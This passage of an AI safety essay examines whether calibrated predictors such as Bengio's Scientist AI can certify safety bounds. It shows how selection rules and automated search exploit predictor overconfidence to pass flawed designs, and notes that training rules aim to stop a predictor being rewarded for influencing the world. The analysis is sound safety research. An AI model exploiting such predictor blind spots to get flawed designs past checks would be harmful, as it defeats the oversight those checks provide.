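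A designer might therefore ask a predictor whether $R_{\text{shell}}$ is below one in a billion. Finding several dangerous predictors in a small random sample from one band would be strong evidence against the claim. Finding none in a sample of 3,000 would only rule out a dangerous share of 0.1% or more in that band. Because sampling can refute such claims more easily than it can confirm them, a record of settled claims would contain too many false ones, as it might for conjectures.

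Scientist AI's training rules also slow down feedback. Each predictor learns from a fixed dataset, so developers can use newly settled claims only in the next training run, whereas the efficient forecasters with proven calibration correct themselves after every outcome. Developers may not choose between trained versions by comparing errors measured after deployment. Bengio and colleagues impose these rules so that training never rewards a predictor for influencing the world.

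### Choosing designs by their credences

Designs picked for their high scores often turn out worse than those scores suggest. If each score is a design's true quality plus a random error, the top scores tend to have errors in their favour. Calibrated credences already allow for this. If 95% of the designs given a credence of 95% satisfy their bound, someone who picks all of those designs will be right 95% of the time. The same holds for picking the highest-scoring of several designs, as long as the other designs' scores carry no further information about the one picked.

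Selection by anything else can break calibration. Suppose some designs use a mathematical approximation that the predictor tends to trust too much:

| Designs given 95% | Number | Satisfy the bound |
|---|---|---|
| With the approximation | 20 | 16 (80%) |
| Without it | 80 | 79 (99%) |
| All | 100 | 95 (95%) |

If engineers prefer designs with the approximation because they train faster, one in five of their choices will fail instead of one in twenty. This will happen even if the engineers don't know about the predictor's mistake and never look at its scores.

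An automated search can make the problem worse by creating new designs. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* describes how a search for good plans in an overconfident model of the world can find "false treasures" that exist only in the model. Suppose 99 of 100 designs with a score of 99% satisfy their bound, and the remaining one violates it but gets the same score because the predictor made a mistake. Suppose a search for more high-scoring designs then finds ten variants of each sound design but 500 of the flawed one, because the mistake is easy to repeat. Only 990 of the 1,490 new designs (66%) satisfy their bound, but the predictor gives them all 99%.

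A predictor that was unbiased under every efficient selection rule would protect against such choices, since the engineers' preference and the search could both serve as selection rules. Logical inductors have this property only in the limit, and it doesn't cover a search that needs more computation than the permitted rules. Designers choosing a system this year would have no guarantee that the predictor had already corrected the relevant bias.

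### Whether the proved statement is the one that matters

Even a correct proof may leave the safety question open. Levine gives the example of a tool that returns a valid formal proof of an inequality, but a weaker one than the mathematician wanted. Bengio and colleagues' theorem leaves several similar gaps between the bound and the safety of a real system:

- Designers have to define the harmful event. Bengio and colleagues think that a definition able to withstand optimisation would arguably solve the whole problem of making AI systems do what people intend.
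- The theorem measures harm by the ideal probabilities $P_n$. If the data contain too little information about a hazard, these probabilities may be wrong too.
- It excludes misuse and harm from honest mistakes due to limited data or computation.
- Many outputs that each pass a safety check could still do serious harm together, so the system needs a separate check or assumption about their combined effect.

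Judging whether a design is safe requires both a credence that the theorem's conclusion is true and a credence that this conclusion captures what people mean by safe. Suppose a predictor assigns 99% to the first and 90% to the second. The probability that both hold is then between 89% and 90%. Raising the first credence to 99.9% only narrows the range to 89.9% to 90%, so further mathematical certainty adds almost nothing until someone improves the definition of safety.

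*AI Safety* (2026) proposes using Scientist AI alongside independent verification and operational controls. These checks could catch some failures that a theorem's definitions don't cover.

### Using rough credences to direct research

A credence too unreliable to justify approving a design could still help researchers decide what to work on. Khaitan and colleagues' model, for instance, was overconfident but ranked open conjectures usefully. Heuristic estimators could also help if someone found one that worked well.

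Suppose a safety bound needs two lemmas, each of which takes a month to prove or refute, and a predictor gives one a 95% chance of being true and the other 30%. If researchers start with the doubtful lemma, they expect to spend 1 + 0.3 = 1.3 months, because they can stop if it is false. Starting with the likely lemma would take 1 + 0.95 = 1.95 months on average. Even if the doubtful lemma's true chance were 50%, starting with it would take 1.5 months on average, so a 20-point error in that credence would not change the best order.

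Mistakes in ranking mostly waste time, since researchers still have to prove the bound before relying on it. The main danger is that they never work on a good idea because the predictor rates it poorly. They could check for this by occasionally trying to settle low-ranked claims picked at random.

Designers could also let a credence block a design but never approve one. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* suggests a similar rule for an AI system's actions. The rule would block an action if the probability of it breaking the safety requirements exceeded a threshold on any plausible reading of those requirements. An overly pessimistic predictor would delay some safe designs. If a predictor wrongly gave a flawed design a 99% probability of being safe, it would fail to block the design, but the design would still have to pass the other tests.
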